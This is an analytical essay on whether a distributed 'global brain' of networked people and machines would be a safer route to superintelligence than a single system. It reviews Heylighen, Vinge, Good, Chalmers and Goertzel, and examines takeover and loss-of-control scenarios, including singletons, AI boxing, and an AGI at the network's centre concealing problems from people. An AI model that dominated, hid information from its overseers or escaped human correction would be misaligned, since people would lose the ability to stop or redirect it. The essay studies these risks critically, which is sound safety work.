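# Would a Global Brain of Networked Minds Be a Safer Route to the Singularity Than a Single Superintelligent System?

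## What the global brain and the singularity are, and what the question asks

The global brain is the worldwide network of people, computers and institutions, viewed as one information-processing system with an intelligence of its own. The technological singularity is a transition in which intelligence far above the human level appears and people can no longer predict the future from past trends. Philosophers, librarians and a Jesuit palaeontologist developed most of what became the global brain idea, while the singularity came from mathematicians and science fiction writers. People connected the two ideas in the early 1990s, when the Internet was growing so fast that a network of people and machines began to look like a possible route to superintelligence, an intelligence that greatly exceeds the best humans in nearly every field.

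Some thinkers hope a network would be safer. They reason that nobody could correct a single machine that surpassed everyone, whereas a network would grow gradually and keep people as part of it. Critics reply that a network as a whole can go wrong, or that a single system would overtake it anyway.

### The global brain before 1996

Francis Heylighen, a systems theorist at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, defines the global brain in *Conceptions of a Global Brain* as the collectively intelligent network that people form with their computers, knowledge bases and communication links. He adds that "no individual, organization or machine is in control" of it. Its knowledge is spread across all its parts, and its decisions emerge from their interactions.

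Wikipedia is an example of collective intelligence, the ability of a group to solve problems that its members could not solve alone. One reader corrects a wrong date, another adds a reference, and a third splits a long article in two. Nobody assigns the work. Each change stays on the page, where other people see it and find more to fix. By 2010 the English edition had over 3 million articles, and no contributor could have written more than a small fraction of them. Wikipedia is also a modest case of emergence, the appearance in a whole system of behaviour that would be hard to predict from its parts. Heylighen regards it as close to a world memory but still far from an active, autonomous brain.

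Heylighen sorts the writers who arrived at the idea of a global brain into three classes. Organicists picture society as a living body, encyclopedists want a universal store of knowledge, and emergentists expect a new level of consciousness.

The comparison of societies to organisms is at least as old as Aristotle. The philosopher Herbert Spencer set it out carefully in his 1860 essay *The Social Organism*, listing four likenesses. Societies and organisms both start small and grow, and both become more complex as they do. Their parts come to depend on one another until none can live alone, and the whole outlives its parts. Nobody designs any of this. No ruler ordered Lancashire to make cotton or Sheffield to make cutlery, yet people had come to rely on the resulting division of labour so completely that Spencer thought its sudden end would kill multitudes within a week.

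Spencer also saw that a society differs from an animal in having "no corporate consciousness". An animal's parts rightly serve the whole because the animal has a single consciousness, but in a society only the members can be happy or miserable. In Spencer's scheme, individuals therefore should not be made to serve the whole. A global brain that made its own decisions would somewhat weaken this argument, although a system can presumably make decisions without feeling anything.

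Organicism also tends to defend whatever political order exists, Heylighen objects, because it leaves out conflict. When the plebeians of Rome rebelled, the consul Menenius Agrippa told them that the hands should not revolt against the rest of the body. Marxists later rejected the comparison of society to a body because it defended the existing order, and free-market economists rejected it because it reduced individuals to cells. The idea survived outside sociology. In 1993 the biologist Gregory Stock described "Metaman", a superorganism of humans and machines whose railways and communication lines grow much as arteries and nerves do.

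Encyclopedists started from the practical problem that, by the late nineteenth century, no book could hold what people knew. The Belgian documentalist Paul Otlet designed a system of linked documents, and in 1935 he imagined a machine that would record everything as it happened and let anyone read any passage from an armchair, on a personal screen. At about the same time, the novelist H. G. Wells proposed a "world brain", a permanent world encyclopaedia with a large staff to index human knowledge and keep the index current. Wells wanted microfilm copies on several continents, so that no bomb could destroy the whole, and one editorial organisation to digest the contents. Control would therefore be central even though the storage was spread out, as can also happen in a network of scattered machines.

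On Tim Berners-Lee's World Wide Web of 1991, anyone could publish a document and link it to any other without going through an editor. Heylighen considers this more robust and democratic than the centralised schemes, though it also lets in a lot of poor information. He thinks the encyclopedists relied too much on planning and underestimated how hard it is to unify knowledge that keeps changing and depends on context.

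The best-known emergentist, the French priest and palaeontologist Pierre Teilhard de Chardin, set out his view in the 1947 essay *The Formation of the Noosphere*. The noosphere is the global web of thought and communication, which Teilhard saw as the next layer of evolution after the biosphere. He thought complexity and consciousness rise together, so a humanity with enough connections would eventually form something like a single mind. He insisted that the theory did not compete with theology, but the Vatican suppressed his views, and his major works appeared only after his death in 1955.

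Peter Russell, a British physicist interested in Eastern religions, coined the phrase "global brain" in 1982 and hoped that meditation would help to bring it about. In 1995 the complexity theorist Gottfried Mayer-Kress and his co-author Barczys tried to give the idea a scientific basis. They argued that complex systems jump to a new level of organisation once they have enough components with fast enough links. They put the number of neurons in the brain at 10 billion, a figure the human population was approaching. Heylighen points out that most estimates now put the number of neurons at about 100 billion, so the two figures don't match. Even a perfect match would have explained little. Biologists who study earlier mergers, such as that of single cells into animals, find that they are rare and that each needed some way to stop free riders, members that take the benefits and contribute nothing.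 Heylighen tries to supply the missing mechanism with his own theory, which combines evolution and cybernetics.

The Internet-era version of the global brain still uses the language of Spencer and Teilhard. *The Global Brain as a Model of the Future Information Society* (Heylighen and Lenartowicz, 2017) describes the information network as a nervous system for the planet's social superorganism. Its optimism also predates the Internet. Wells promised world peace, and Teilhard promised a spiritual union. Fear of what a superhuman mind might do to people came mainly from writers on the singularity.

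### The intelligence explosion and Vinge's four routes

The statistician I. J. Good (1965) opened *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* by stating that human survival depends on building such a machine early. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Because designing machines is one of those activities, an ultraintelligent machine could design a better machine, which could design a better one still, and this "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. Good thought it more likely than not that someone would build the first ultraintelligent machine in the twentieth century. He wrote that it would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

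The philosopher David Chalmers, in *The Singularity*, credits Good with the basic argument and describes the explosion as a chain in which each generation of machines creates a more intelligent one. The speed of the explosion depends on how the machines' intelligence affects the rate of further progress. Suppose *I* is the level of machine intelligence, on some suitable scale, and *k* is a constant. If the growth rate of *I* is proportional to *I*, so that d*I*/d*t* = *kI*, growth is exponential, and the level doubles at regular intervals and stays finite at every date. If smarter machines also raise the percentage growth rate, a simple model is d*I*/d*t* = *kI*². Its solution, starting from a level *I*₀, is *I*(*t*) = *I*₀ / (1 − *kI*₀*t*), which goes to infinity at the finite time *t* = 1/(*kI*₀). Each doubling takes half as long as the one before, so if the first took one year, infinitely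 many more would fit into the following year.

Mathematicians call this hyperbolic growth, and the point where it becomes infinite is a singularity in the strict sense. No physical system reaches that point. In the Google DeepMind report *From AGI to ASI*, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) expect that frictions in any finite system would flatten the curve into an S-shape well before then. They also observe that people now use "singularity" for any very rapid take-off, whether or not its growth is hyperbolic. We don't know how high the curve would rise before flattening, and the danger depends far more on that height than on whether the curve is truly hyperbolic.

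Good's proviso about docility is an early version of what researchers now call alignment, which means making an AI system's goals and behaviour match what people intend or value. Heylighen (2026), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, illustrates why this is difficult with King Midas, who wished for everything he touched to turn to gold and forgot that he also wanted to eat. People rely on far more values than they can list, so any list they give a machine will have gaps. Heylighen doubts that today's language models have goals of their own, but accepts that getting them to apply human values well is a real problem. The fear of superintelligence also depends on the premise, stated in *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), that greater intelligence does not bring benevolence. Philosophers in the Kantian tradition have argued instead that a more rational being would understand morality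 better and act on it. If they were right, the choice of route to the singularity would matter much less.

Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, gave the idea its modern form in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993). He used the word "singularity" for the point at which superhuman intelligence arrives and existing models fail. Vinge notes that the mathematician John von Neumann had already spoken of an approaching singularity, but apparently had ordinary technological progress in mind. Vinge argues that humans can solve problems thousands of times faster than natural selection because they can test possibilities in their heads, while natural selection tests an animal's design through its survival or death. He expected a superhuman mind to bring a further jump of that size. He predicted that this would happen between 2005 and 2030, and the end of that range is now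 four years away.

Vinge's essay gives four ways the singularity might happen. Engineers might build a superhumanly intelligent computer. Large computer networks, together with their users, might "wake up" as a superhuman entity. A person and a computer might become so closely linked that the pair counts as superhuman. Or biologists might improve the human brain itself. Vinge called the second and third routes intelligence amplification, and thought it was probably easier than pure AI because evolution has already solved the hardest design problems in humans. He judged that the Internet was advancing faster than any other form of intelligence amplification and might lead to the singularity "before anything else".

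Vinge thought that if the singularity was possible at all, nobody could prevent it, because each advance in automation gives such an advantage that a ban only ensures someone else gets it first. People could still set the initial conditions, much as a small push decides how an avalanche starts, so the choice between routes mattered. Vinge admits he had hoped intelligence amplification would turn out clearly safer, but it did not. Amplified individuals could form a "rather sinister elite". Humans carry millions of years of evolved competitiveness, so a mind that engineers built from nothing might well be gentler than one with a human core. Even an Internet that woke up along with all mankind "can be viewed as a nightmare". Vinge gave no argument for that last point and cited only a science-fiction novel, Michael Swanwick's *Vacuum Flowers*, so it shows little more than that the worry existed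 in 1993.

Vinge returned to the subject in 2012, by which time Wikipedia and social networks had provided real examples. He added a fifth route, a world of tiny networked devices, and described the promise and danger of each route. He expected the routes to develop together and affect one another. He thought the network route was the most obvious success, but that group minds could steal and do violence, and that outsiders could hijack them, infiltrate them or feed them false information. He worried most about a large nationalist group mind that a government encourages and then cannot restrain. He also thought that wreckers always have the easier job, although Wikipedia's survival had made him less pessimistic about them than he had been ten years earlier.

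### Two routes and a possible end state

On the single-system route, one AI system or one developer's group of systems becomes superintelligent first and dominates. On the distributed route, superhuman intelligence arises from many interacting people and machines, with none of them in charge. Either route may pass through artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI system or group of systems able to do the range of mental tasks people do.

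The routes are less separate in practice than in theory. Genewein and colleagues describe four pathways from AGI to superintelligence: more computing power and data, new kinds of algorithm, large collectives of AI systems, and AI that speeds up AI research. All four may advance at once. Genewein and colleagues also note that one superintelligence might consist of millions of running copies. The classification depends on who directs the copies, so a million copies that one company sets to work on one goal belong to the single-system route.

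The distributed route has also changed in who does the thinking. Wells and Teilhard gave that role to people. *Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) describes AGI as a "state of affairs", a mature, decentralised economy of AI agents, which are systems that pursue a task over many steps using tools and sometimes other agents. People in this economy mostly coordinate and check. An argument that a network is safe because it is made of humans therefore does not apply to a network in which humans mostly approve the results.

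The answer also depends on how capable a system must be to count as superintelligent. If it only has to outperform any single person, a large scientific field arguably qualifies already, which would settle the question in the network's favor by definition. Genewein and colleagues avoid this by using groups as the comparison. Their superintelligence must reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on one problem with 2010 technology, and do so in perhaps a tenth of the time. By this standard, a global brain would have to go well beyond what human institutions already achieve.

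Either route could end in a singleton. Nick Bostrom's *What is a Singleton?* (2005) defines this as a world with one decision-making agency at the highest level, able to prevent any threat to its own supremacy and to control the major features of its domain. A superintelligent machine could be a singleton, as could a world dictatorship or a democratic world republic whose citizens have conflicting aims. Bostrom would also count all advanced cultures together as a single agency if they came to accept the same basic values, even without conquest. A global brain could become a singleton this way while keeping all its parts. Bostrom sees real advantages in a good singleton, but says the main risk is that "all the eggs are in one basket." He thinks a singleton is more likely than not in the long run.

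### Three separate claims

The view that a global brain would be a safer route to the singularity combines three claims, each of which can be true or false independently of the others.

1. A network of people and machines becomes superintelligent before any single system does.
2. While it lasts, such a network is safer than a single superintelligent system.
3. The network stays distributed, instead of ending in one dominant system.

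"Safer" here means a lower chance of human extinction or of permanent loss of human control. Unemployment, inequality and bad government count only so far as they lead to one of those. Nobody controls a global brain as Heylighen defines it, so this report uses "human control" in a looser sense, to mean that people acting together can stop the system or change its course. For example, although nobody controls the world economy, people can still pass laws, close a firm or stop trading with a country. Human control is permanently lost when people can no longer stop or redirect the system and have no way to regain that ability, which could happen in a network without any machine seizing power.

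If the network comes first but is dangerous, the world gets the outcome Vinge feared, even though no single machine caused it. A safe network that develops slowly helps only if governments or companies can hold single systems back for long enough, which makes the question more about policy than prediction. The network may also arrive first, operate safely for some years, and then give way to one system that outgrows the rest. People would have gained time, but its value would depend on whether they used it to solve alignment and on whose system took over.

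The claims also need different evidence. Whether a network gets there first depends on rates of progress and on whether groups of machines and people outperform the best single system on the same budget. Its safety depends on whether an error in one part spreads to others and whether anyone notices in time. A network of rough equals will be hard to keep if a small lead in intelligence helps its owner gain a larger one, as in Good's argument, but it may last if new methods spread quickly and rivals catch up.

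## Heylighen's argument that only a network can become superintelligent, 1996–2015

Heylighen published his first paper on the global brain in 1996 and that year founded the Global Brain Group, an email list for scientists who expected an intelligence to emerge from the Internet. For a long time he wrote mainly about how that intelligence would grow and why people should welcome it. In *The Global Brain as a New Utopia* (2002) he contrasted the idea with the pessimism of the day, and in *The Global Superorganism* (2007) he described world society as a living system in which markets already supply a distributed form of control. In a 2012 symposium on Chalmers's essay about the singularity, he addressed the rival possibility that a single machine would become superintelligent first. Of the 26 contributions, Chalmers counted Heylighen's among about seven that were thoroughly sceptical.

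### A brain in a vat

In *Brain in a Vat Cannot Break Out* (2012), Heylighen argues that a program improving itself inside a computer is much like the brain in the thought experiment, which scientists keep alive without a body. He starts from the situated and embodied view of cognition, that intelligence grows out of a constant exchange between a body and its surroundings. A child learning to pour water watches the stream, feels the jug get lighter and corrects the tilt several times a second. A written description of pouring leaves out nearly all of this. Heylighen focuses on the bandwidth of the exchange, meaning how much information passes in and out in a given time, and a program confined to a computer has hardly any.

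Heylighen expects a program that works only on itself to improve less and less, because it takes in nothing new. Eventually it reaches a fixed point, a state that further rounds leave unchanged. He illustrates this with repeated square roots, which take 100 to 10, then to 3.16 and 1.78, and finally settle at 1. Such a program also lacks the values it needs to tell a better version of itself from a worse one, and Heylighen thinks it can get them only by dealing with a rich environment.

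Heylighen argues that a single machine would not overtake the network even if engineers connected it to the world. Any advance that makes one machine more intelligent, such as a faster chip or a better learning method, also helps the network, which has billions of people and computers as well. He concludes that the network stays ahead and that superhuman intelligence can arise only in distributed form.

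In his reply to the symposium, Chalmers did not dispute that bodies and culture might be essential, but wrote that engineers can build them in if they are. They could put the AI in a robot among other intelligent systems, or simulate an environment along with the mind inside it. Heylighen's worry that the AI would lack values would then no longer apply, because he based it only on the poor environment. I think this reply succeeds against the 2012 argument as stated. An AI may well need a rich environment to become superintelligent, but that is a much weaker claim than saying it must be a network with nobody in charge.

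Heylighen had already given a more practical reason in 2011, when the AI researcher Ben Goertzel interviewed him for *H+ Magazine*. He said the only practical way he could see to get enough bandwidth was for the system to use all the sensors and effectors in the world, an effector being anything that lets a system act. At the time, that mostly meant people with smartphones. He thought it was merely a question of hardware whether the program itself ran on a few machines or across the whole Internet.

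### Does self-improvement run out?

Repeated square roots converge only because of the function Heylighen chose, so they are a poor guide to self-improvement in general. Each step halves the logarithm of the number, so after *n* steps 100 becomes 100 to the power 1/2ⁿ, which approaches 1. Positive values below 1 rise towards it, from 0.01 to 0.1, 0.32 and 0.56, which is perhaps a better picture of a program whose gains keep shrinking.

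If we repeatedly square a number instead of taking its square root, the fixed point is still 1, since 1² = 1, but a value that starts just above 1 moves away from it: 1.1, 1.21, 1.46, 2.14, 4.59, 21.1. Nearby values move towards a fixed point if the function's slope there is between −1 and 1, and away from it if the slope is steeper. At 1, the slope is ½ for the square root and 2 for squaring. Doubling leaves no positive number unchanged, and 100 goes to 200, 400, 800 and so on without limit. Self-improvement could resemble any of these, depending on how much a gain in intelligence adds to a system's ability to design its successor. We can't determine that by arithmetic.

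Drew McDermott, a computer scientist in the same symposium, made the point more carefully. If every gain is exponentially smaller than the one before, the total never passes a certain limit, just as 1 + ½ + ¼ + … never passes 2. Chalmers answered that his definitions exclude this case. They require each generation to beat the last by at least some fixed amount δ, so *n* generations bring a gain of at least *n*δ, which grows without limit as *n* increases. The reply is correct, but a definition cannot guarantee that such generations will exist. To argue that they will, Chalmers relies on his proportionality thesis, that an increase of δ in a system's intelligence brings an increase of δ in the intelligence of the systems it can design. He admits that he has no knockdown argument that AI far beyond the human level is possible, and he suspects that his case may depend largely on this thesis.

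A teacher in one of Chalmers's audiences showed how easily the thesis could fail. A superteacher would surpass every existing teacher at all kinds of teaching, including teaching teachers. They could therefore produce even better teachers, and a "teaching explosion" would follow, but nobody expects one. A teacher who is 10% better doesn't reliably produce pupils who are 10% better, and teaching can't remove the limits of the human brain. AI design may be different because a designer can change the machine itself, but that claim needs evidence.

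A stricter version of Heylighen's claim does hold. A closed, deterministic program with *N* bits of memory has at most 2ᴺ possible states, so it must eventually repeat one and loop from then on. But a thousand bits allow far more states than there are atoms in the observable universe, and the theorem doesn't establish how intelligent the program will be when it starts to loop. It might stop improving only after it is well above any human level. Chalmers adds that even a machine near the upper limit of intelligence could become vastly more powerful by running faster. He imagines one that achieves in a second what hundreds of geniuses on the Manhattan Project achieved in years.

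A closed program also cannot discover new facts about the outside world, and here Heylighen is right. For some subjects this hardly matters. In 2017 DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, with no human games to study, and beat Stockfish, then among the strongest chess programs. The rules of chess determine who wins, which gave it a standard of better and worse play without a body or culture. Chess is an easy case for this kind of learning, and it is unclear how many important skills resemble it.

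### Stand-alone AI since 2012

In his 2012 paper, Heylighen could point to how little progress stand-alone AI had made. But in July 2025, language models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a yearly contest for the world's best school pupils. Each solved five of the six problems and wrote its proofs in ordinary language.

A supporter of the embodied view could say that mathematics was always the most likely exception because, like chess, it has a clear test of success and requires no physical action. But an intelligence explosion requires only a machine that is very good at designing AI, and that work consists largely of mathematics, programming and experiments run on computers. A system that is bad at physical tasks could therefore still start the process that Good described.

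Physical skill has also advanced faster than Heylighen's argument would suggest. The AI developer Anthropic found that language models are quickly getting better at robotics, and that newer models are substantially better at turning what they see into suitable actions. Models mostly failed when they had to control a robot's joints directly, but they completed real navigation and manipulation tasks when they supervised a controller that engineers had trained beforehand. Relying on another program for motor skills is some way from the continuous bodily learning that Heylighen had in mind, but it may be enough.

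Robots have also needed less bandwidth than experts thought. In Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots, and they beat it*, the designer of a set of hard manipulation tasks says he wildly underestimated what a robot could do with cameras and simple grippers. He had assumed spreading peanut butter and inserting a key would need a sense of force. Robots at the company Physical Intelligence do both using only vision. They learned from demonstrations in which a person steers the robot through a task hundreds of times.

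If self-improvement were already close to a fixed point, gains should be getting smaller. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found an acceleration on three of its four measures at about the time developers introduced reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. This counts against the idea that gains were already shrinking. It doesn't prove that AI was improving AI, because in the same few months developers also gave models more computing power for each answer and made heavier use of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward).

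The fourth measure fitted a steady trend. It comes from a test that gives models only five attempts to submit working code and no access to external tools. Heylighen might see this as consistent with his argument, since progress sped up on every measure except the one from the most closed-off setting. Epoch AI suggests instead that recent training has not concentrated on that kind of test, though models kept improving on it.

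Heylighen gave a good defence against much of this evidence before it existed. He told Goertzel in 2011 that even a brilliant local AI could solve few real problems without the trillions of pieces of data that people had put on the Internet. He said the same of Watson, IBM's question-answering system, and suspected that IBM was playing down how much the system relied on public data. This was a good forecast, since language models learned from humanity's shared writing, their users reach them over the Internet, and some of them look things up there while they work. On this view, language models have always been parts of the global brain rather than stand-alone systems, so their success counts as the global brain's.

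I accept the history in this defence, but anyone who makes it concedes the part of the argument that bears on safety. A company that trains a model on the writing of billions of people still owns and directs the model, so it is following the single-system route. The writers cannot take their contribution back. A superintelligence might get all its knowledge from the network and still do whatever it or its owner chooses.

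### Does the network stay ahead?

Heylighen's last step can mean two things. If the network includes every machine, it stays ahead by definition, because it can do whatever its best machine can do and a little more. But then the global brain would also count as ahead in a world where one company's system did all the important thinking and everybody else merely used it. The step is relevant to safety only if it means that the rest of the network keeps up with the leading machine, which requires advances to spread.

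Heylighen knew that companies often keep their methods secret. In the IEET interview, Goertzel pointed out that Google would never explain its rankings, because the formulas were its property. Heylighen agreed that commercial secrecy was a major obstacle to a true global brain. He suspected that he could improve YouTube's recommendations, but he couldn't show it without knowing how they worked. A developer with a new training method has the same incentive to keep it secret. The network benefits when the resulting product goes on sale, but the owner sets the terms and the date.

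It is also hard to say when one system is "ahead" of another. Heylighen regards intelligence as a partial order, meaning that some things cannot be ranked against each other. A hedgehog and a magpie may each solve problems that the other cannot, in which case neither is more intelligent. He called any attempt to put the Internet and a human on one scale a hopeless quest. Goertzel mentioned a definition by Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter that averages a system's performance over all possible problems, but the result depends on how much weight each problem gets. For judging safety, the weights should favour problems whose solution brings power, such as breaking into computers, raising money, persuading officials and designing better AI. A network might be far better than any machine at running hospitals but still be worse than a machine at solving these problems.

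### Why the network was supposed to be safe

The 2012 argument is about which route will succeed. It doesn't try to prove that this route is safe, but it gives reasons for hope, which Heylighen's other writings develop. The most interesting is that a network could learn people's values from billions of their choices. People cannot write down everything they care about, as the story of King Midas illustrates. In 2011, recommendation systems were already doing something similar by inferring customers' tastes from past purchases. Heylighen describes a more general model in *The Global Brain*, an abstract for a talk. People and devices are agents, joined by links of varying strength. Problems and opportunities, which he calls challenges, travel along the links, and a link grows stronger whenever an agent benefits from what it delivers. Over many rounds, useful connections should multiply and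 friction between agents should fall, without anyone having to specify the values in advance.

However, such a network learns only from the agents on each link. If a factory and its customers both gain from a trade, the link between them strengthens, even when the factory poisons a river that other people drink from. The harm to these people affects that link only if some other link carries their complaint back to the factory. Choices are also an unreliable record of what people value, since a person may click on something and soon regret it. Heylighen admitted, too, that a company could secretly take payment to rank items higher.

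Even if all this could be fixed, learning values from people would give the network only a small advantage, because a single system can do it too. Language models learn a great deal about human values from their training texts. The network's real advantage is that it can keep learning, with people's choices correcting it for as long as it still responds to them.

This depends on people remaining necessary. A global brain that thinks with human brains and acts through human hands can hardly dispose of people, and they can refuse to cooperate. In 2011 that seemed a strong safeguard. *Robot-Use Agents*, an essay on MIT's website, describes a development that could weaken it. AI agents can already use almost any digital tool, and according to the essay, they may soon be able to use any robot or Internet-connected device. They are still slow and unreliable, though the essay suggests that engineers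 will probably overcome both problems. A single system could then use these machines as the worldwide body that Heylighen thought only a network could have. People would still matter for having recorded the demonstrations that taught it, but they would have little bargaining power once all the demonstrations were recorded.

In *The God Test*, which Undark (2026) reviewed, Robert Wright accepts the change and revises the idea of the global brain to fit it. He writes that its neurons increasingly consist "not just of human brains but of AIs". His description is probably closer to the truth by now than Heylighen's was, but it removes the guarantee, because the more of the thinking AIs do, the less the network would lose if humans refused to cooperate.

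Heylighen also expected the change to be smooth. He told Goertzel that the move to a global brain would follow an S-curve, with nearly exponential growth at first, then a steady rise and finally a provisional halt. He thought the steady phase might have begun around 2000, because people already seemed too overwhelmed by change to innovate any faster. He called this a decidedly subjective impression. The acceleration that Epoch AI found suggests he dated this phase too early.

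An S-curve can still be very steep. In its standard form, the growth rate is d*I*/d*t* = *rI*(1 − *I*/*K*), where *I* is the level of intelligence, *K* is its ceiling and *r* is the initial rate of growth. The climb from 10% to 90% of the ceiling takes about 4.4/*r*. If intelligence at first doubles once a year, the climb takes a little over six years. If it doubles once a month, the climb takes about six months, which is too short for any parliament to do much. A low *r* makes a transition manageable, but a network doesn't guarantee a low *r*.

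### "Return to Eden?"

Heylighen's most hopeful account, *Return to Eden?* (2013), came soon after the reply to Chalmers. In it, he expects the global brain to acquire practical versions of four divine attributes within a few decades. It will be omniscient in that it contains whatever knowledge people need to solve their problems, and omnipresent in that they can reach it anywhere at any time. It will be omnipotent in that it can provide any product or service at negligible cost, and omnibenevolent in that it aims at the greatest happiness of the greatest number. He compares the result to the Garden of Eden, except that its inhabitants would keep developing their abilities and creating new knowledge.

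A sympathetic summary in HuffPost (2014) lists the technologies that were supposed to bring this about. Artificial intelligence and online courses would spread knowledge, sensors and wearable computers would make the system available everywhere, and robots and 3D printers would make goods almost free. The summary names no technology for benevolence and admits that this attribute is the hardest to justify. It relies instead on a trend for people to become less violent as they become richer, better educated and better connected. The trend may be real, but it provides very little evidence about a network in which machines, not people, make most of the decisions. Benevolence is also the attribute that matters most for safety, because omnipotence without it would be a disaster.

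To his credit, Heylighen never claimed that the road would be easy. *Return to Eden?* warns of four dangers above all:

- cascading failures, which spread quickly because everything has links to everything else;
- "psychological parasites", which spread from mind to mind and make people lose touch with reality;
- a loss of human abilities through a passive and unnatural way of life;
- a conservative backlash against changes that come too fast.

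He adds that the system is non-linear, so nobody can predict exactly what such disturbances will do. This is hard to reconcile with his smooth curve. He had already warned in 2007 that removing friction from a society makes some of its processes less stable. He proposes several precautions, including a "global immune system".

*The Third Story of the Universe* (Heylighen, Beigi and Vidal, 2024) still presents the planetary superorganism as the goal, but much of its opening describes people who are overloaded with information and anxious about the future. Heylighen and his coauthors note that false and emotional messages spread more easily than sober ones. A network that learns from human choices will also learn from the choices these people make.

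The list does not include a superintelligent machine that escapes everyone's control. Heylighen's abstract for the talk on the global brain mentions such machines only as an example of the "gloom-and-doom" that his own scenario should counterbalance. Leaving them out would be reasonable if the 2012 argument were sound, since no single machine could then get so far ahead, but that argument is in doubt, which makes the omission serious.

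In the IEET interview, Goertzel asked whether a global brain would take away people's freedom. Heylighen replied that everyone would get as much freedom as they wanted, and gave the example of Google, which offers a list of results and lets a user take the first or keep scrolling. Goertzel objected that a chaotic environment influences people without their noticing, but an organised system with its own goals would do so deliberately, and people might feel just as free while being less free. Heylighen answered that culture already shapes nearly all our beliefs, and that a global brain would at least keep a record of the information behind its advice, which anyone could examine.

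That answer is much weaker now, because a language model stores what it has learned as billions of numbers, and even its developers usually cannot trace a piece of advice back to the texts it came from. Goertzel had another worry, which seems to me at least as important. He and Heylighen had grown up before the network mattered much, and had learned to question things. People who grew up inside it might never think to ask for freedom, even if they would be given all they asked for. They would still formally have the power to redirect the system, but no wish to use it.

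### Goertzel's objection

*Return to Eden?* eventually came out as a chapter of *The End of the Beginning*, a collection that Goertzel edited with the sociologist Ted Goertzel. Heylighen recommended the book to his colleagues in an email, *Book "The End of the Beginning" finally published!* (2015). In *Dialogue 11.1* (2015), one of the chapter discussions printed in the book, a commentator congratulates an author on making a benevolent global brain sound plausible but complains that the author gives no strong argument that it is likely. The commentator's alternative is a disaster in which individual AGI systems become superintelligent and dominant before such a brain has had time to flourish.

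Goertzel had suggested much the same possibility to Heylighen in 2011, but without the disaster. He expected someone, perhaps his own team, to build a human-level AGI on a fairly modest network of computers within a few decades. The AGI would join the global brain and make it far more intelligent. Such AGIs would eventually dominate the global brain because they would be more intelligent than the people in it. Some would finally leave the human world behind, having used it as an incubator. Goertzel saw no clear reason why this should destroy humanity, but he gave no clear reason to rule that out.

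Heylighen replied that the knowledge on the Internet matters more than the local AGI, which could do little without it. Goertzel accepted that this knowledge would be tremendously useful, but thought Watson was the wrong comparison because it looked up answers that people had already written. He thought a real AGI would take what it read into its own thinking and arrive at ideas that weren't in the text, much as a person does.

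Events have supported Goertzel on this point. The Mathematical Olympiad sets new problems every year, so the models could not look up the proofs they wrote. But he seems to have been wrong about the method. Such models learned from enormous amounts of human text, as Heylighen's emphasis on data would suggest, and owed little to the hand-designed cognitive architecture that Goertzel favoured. Even if Heylighen's reply were true, however, it would not meet the objection, because a machine that needs the network can still dominate it, just as landlords can depend on tenants for income and still have power over them.

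Goertzel later moved much of the way towards Heylighen's view. In a more recent book, he writes that early AGI systems will combine with groups of people and narrower AIs, and that the resulting global brain, "rather than any individual AGI software system or robot", will become superintelligent. He thinks a machine takeover would look different if people were turning into the machines, slowly enough to feel that they were becoming a new kind of human. However, a slow change that feels comfortable might be the hardest kind to stop, and people might not be able to stop this one.

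## Proposals to make AI safe by embedding it in a network, 2002–2024

Goertzel expected someone to build an AGI whether or not a global brain was ready for it. In *Nine Ways to Bias Open-Source AGI Toward Friendliness* (2012), he and Joel Pitt, a colleague on the open-source AGI project OpenCog, predict that self-improving machines will eventually become far more intelligent than any system in which people play a significant part. They doubt that anyone can guarantee such machines will behave well, but think people can improve the odds, partly by having AGI develop in close contact with human society.

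This position lies between the two routes. On this view, individual machines will come to matter most, but a network might still shape them. It is nearly the opposite of AI boxing, a safety proposal that would keep an AGI on a computer with as little outside contact as possible. Goertzel and Pitt think a system that rewrites itself in isolation is more likely to develop in a direction nobody wanted.

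### An AGI at the centre of the global brain

In *World Wide Brain*, Goertzel (2002) predicted that the Internet would grow into a distributed intelligence with more than human abilities, and worried about how this would affect individual freedom. In a talk abstract that the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies published as *General Artificial Intelligence and the Global Brain* (2013), he later proposed that an AGI, or a community of AGIs, should study what happens on the Internet and serve as the "central conscious theater" of the global brain.

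The phrase recalls the psychologist Bernard Baars's comparison of the mind to a theatre. Many specialised processes work in the dark, and a few of their results reach the lit stage, where all the other processes can access them and respond. This lets the whole mind work on one problem at a time.

The Internet has many specialists but no such stage. Suppose hospitals in three countries each treat a few cases of an odd pneumonia, while a shipping firm notices its crews are falling ill. None of them can detect the outbreak alone. An AGI that read all their reports could connect the cases, alert everyone concerned and follow up on their answers. In turn, the AGI could use the knowledge, software and people on the Internet to become more intelligent.

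However, nobody controls the global brain as Heylighen defines it, and making an AGI its central theatre would change that. The AGI might never give an order, but it would choose which of a billion events everyone else hears about. If it overlooked or concealed a problem, the rest of the network might not find out. The design therefore needs both an AGI with good goals and channels through which people can share information without it.

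### Learning values from everyone

Goertzel and Pitt hoped to get those goals from the network. Their proposal to link AGI tightly with the global brain would have an AGI control characters in online games and virtual worlds, where it could meet many kinds of people at once. When one of its characters cheated or helped a player, the player's reaction would show how people judge such acts. The system might give more weight to players whom other people seem to accept, measured for example by how often others seek them out again.

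People would also use the network to state explicitly what they value. They could find points of agreement through Wikipedia, social media and online questionnaires, and engineers would use these to set the AGI's top-level goals. As a precedent, Goertzel and Pitt mention that the New Zealand Police let the public help draft a new Policing Act on a wiki in 2007. This process is more deliberate than the learning in Heylighen's model, because people downstream of a polluting factory could object even if they had no dealings with the factory or its customers.

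Goertzel and Pitt wanted to blend people's opinions in a way that keeps enough of each side's essential concerns for both to accept the result. They did not want to average them, because if half the population wants strict privacy and the other half wants complete openness, a system that is half private may satisfy nobody. Their example of blending is a method described by Adam Kahane, in which opponents in South Africa worked through possible futures together as apartheid was ending. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky had proposed that a program should work out what people would want if they knew more and thought faster. Goertzel and Pitt preferred to let people work this out themselves, in conversation, and saw no strong reason to expect that everyone's improved wishes would agree.

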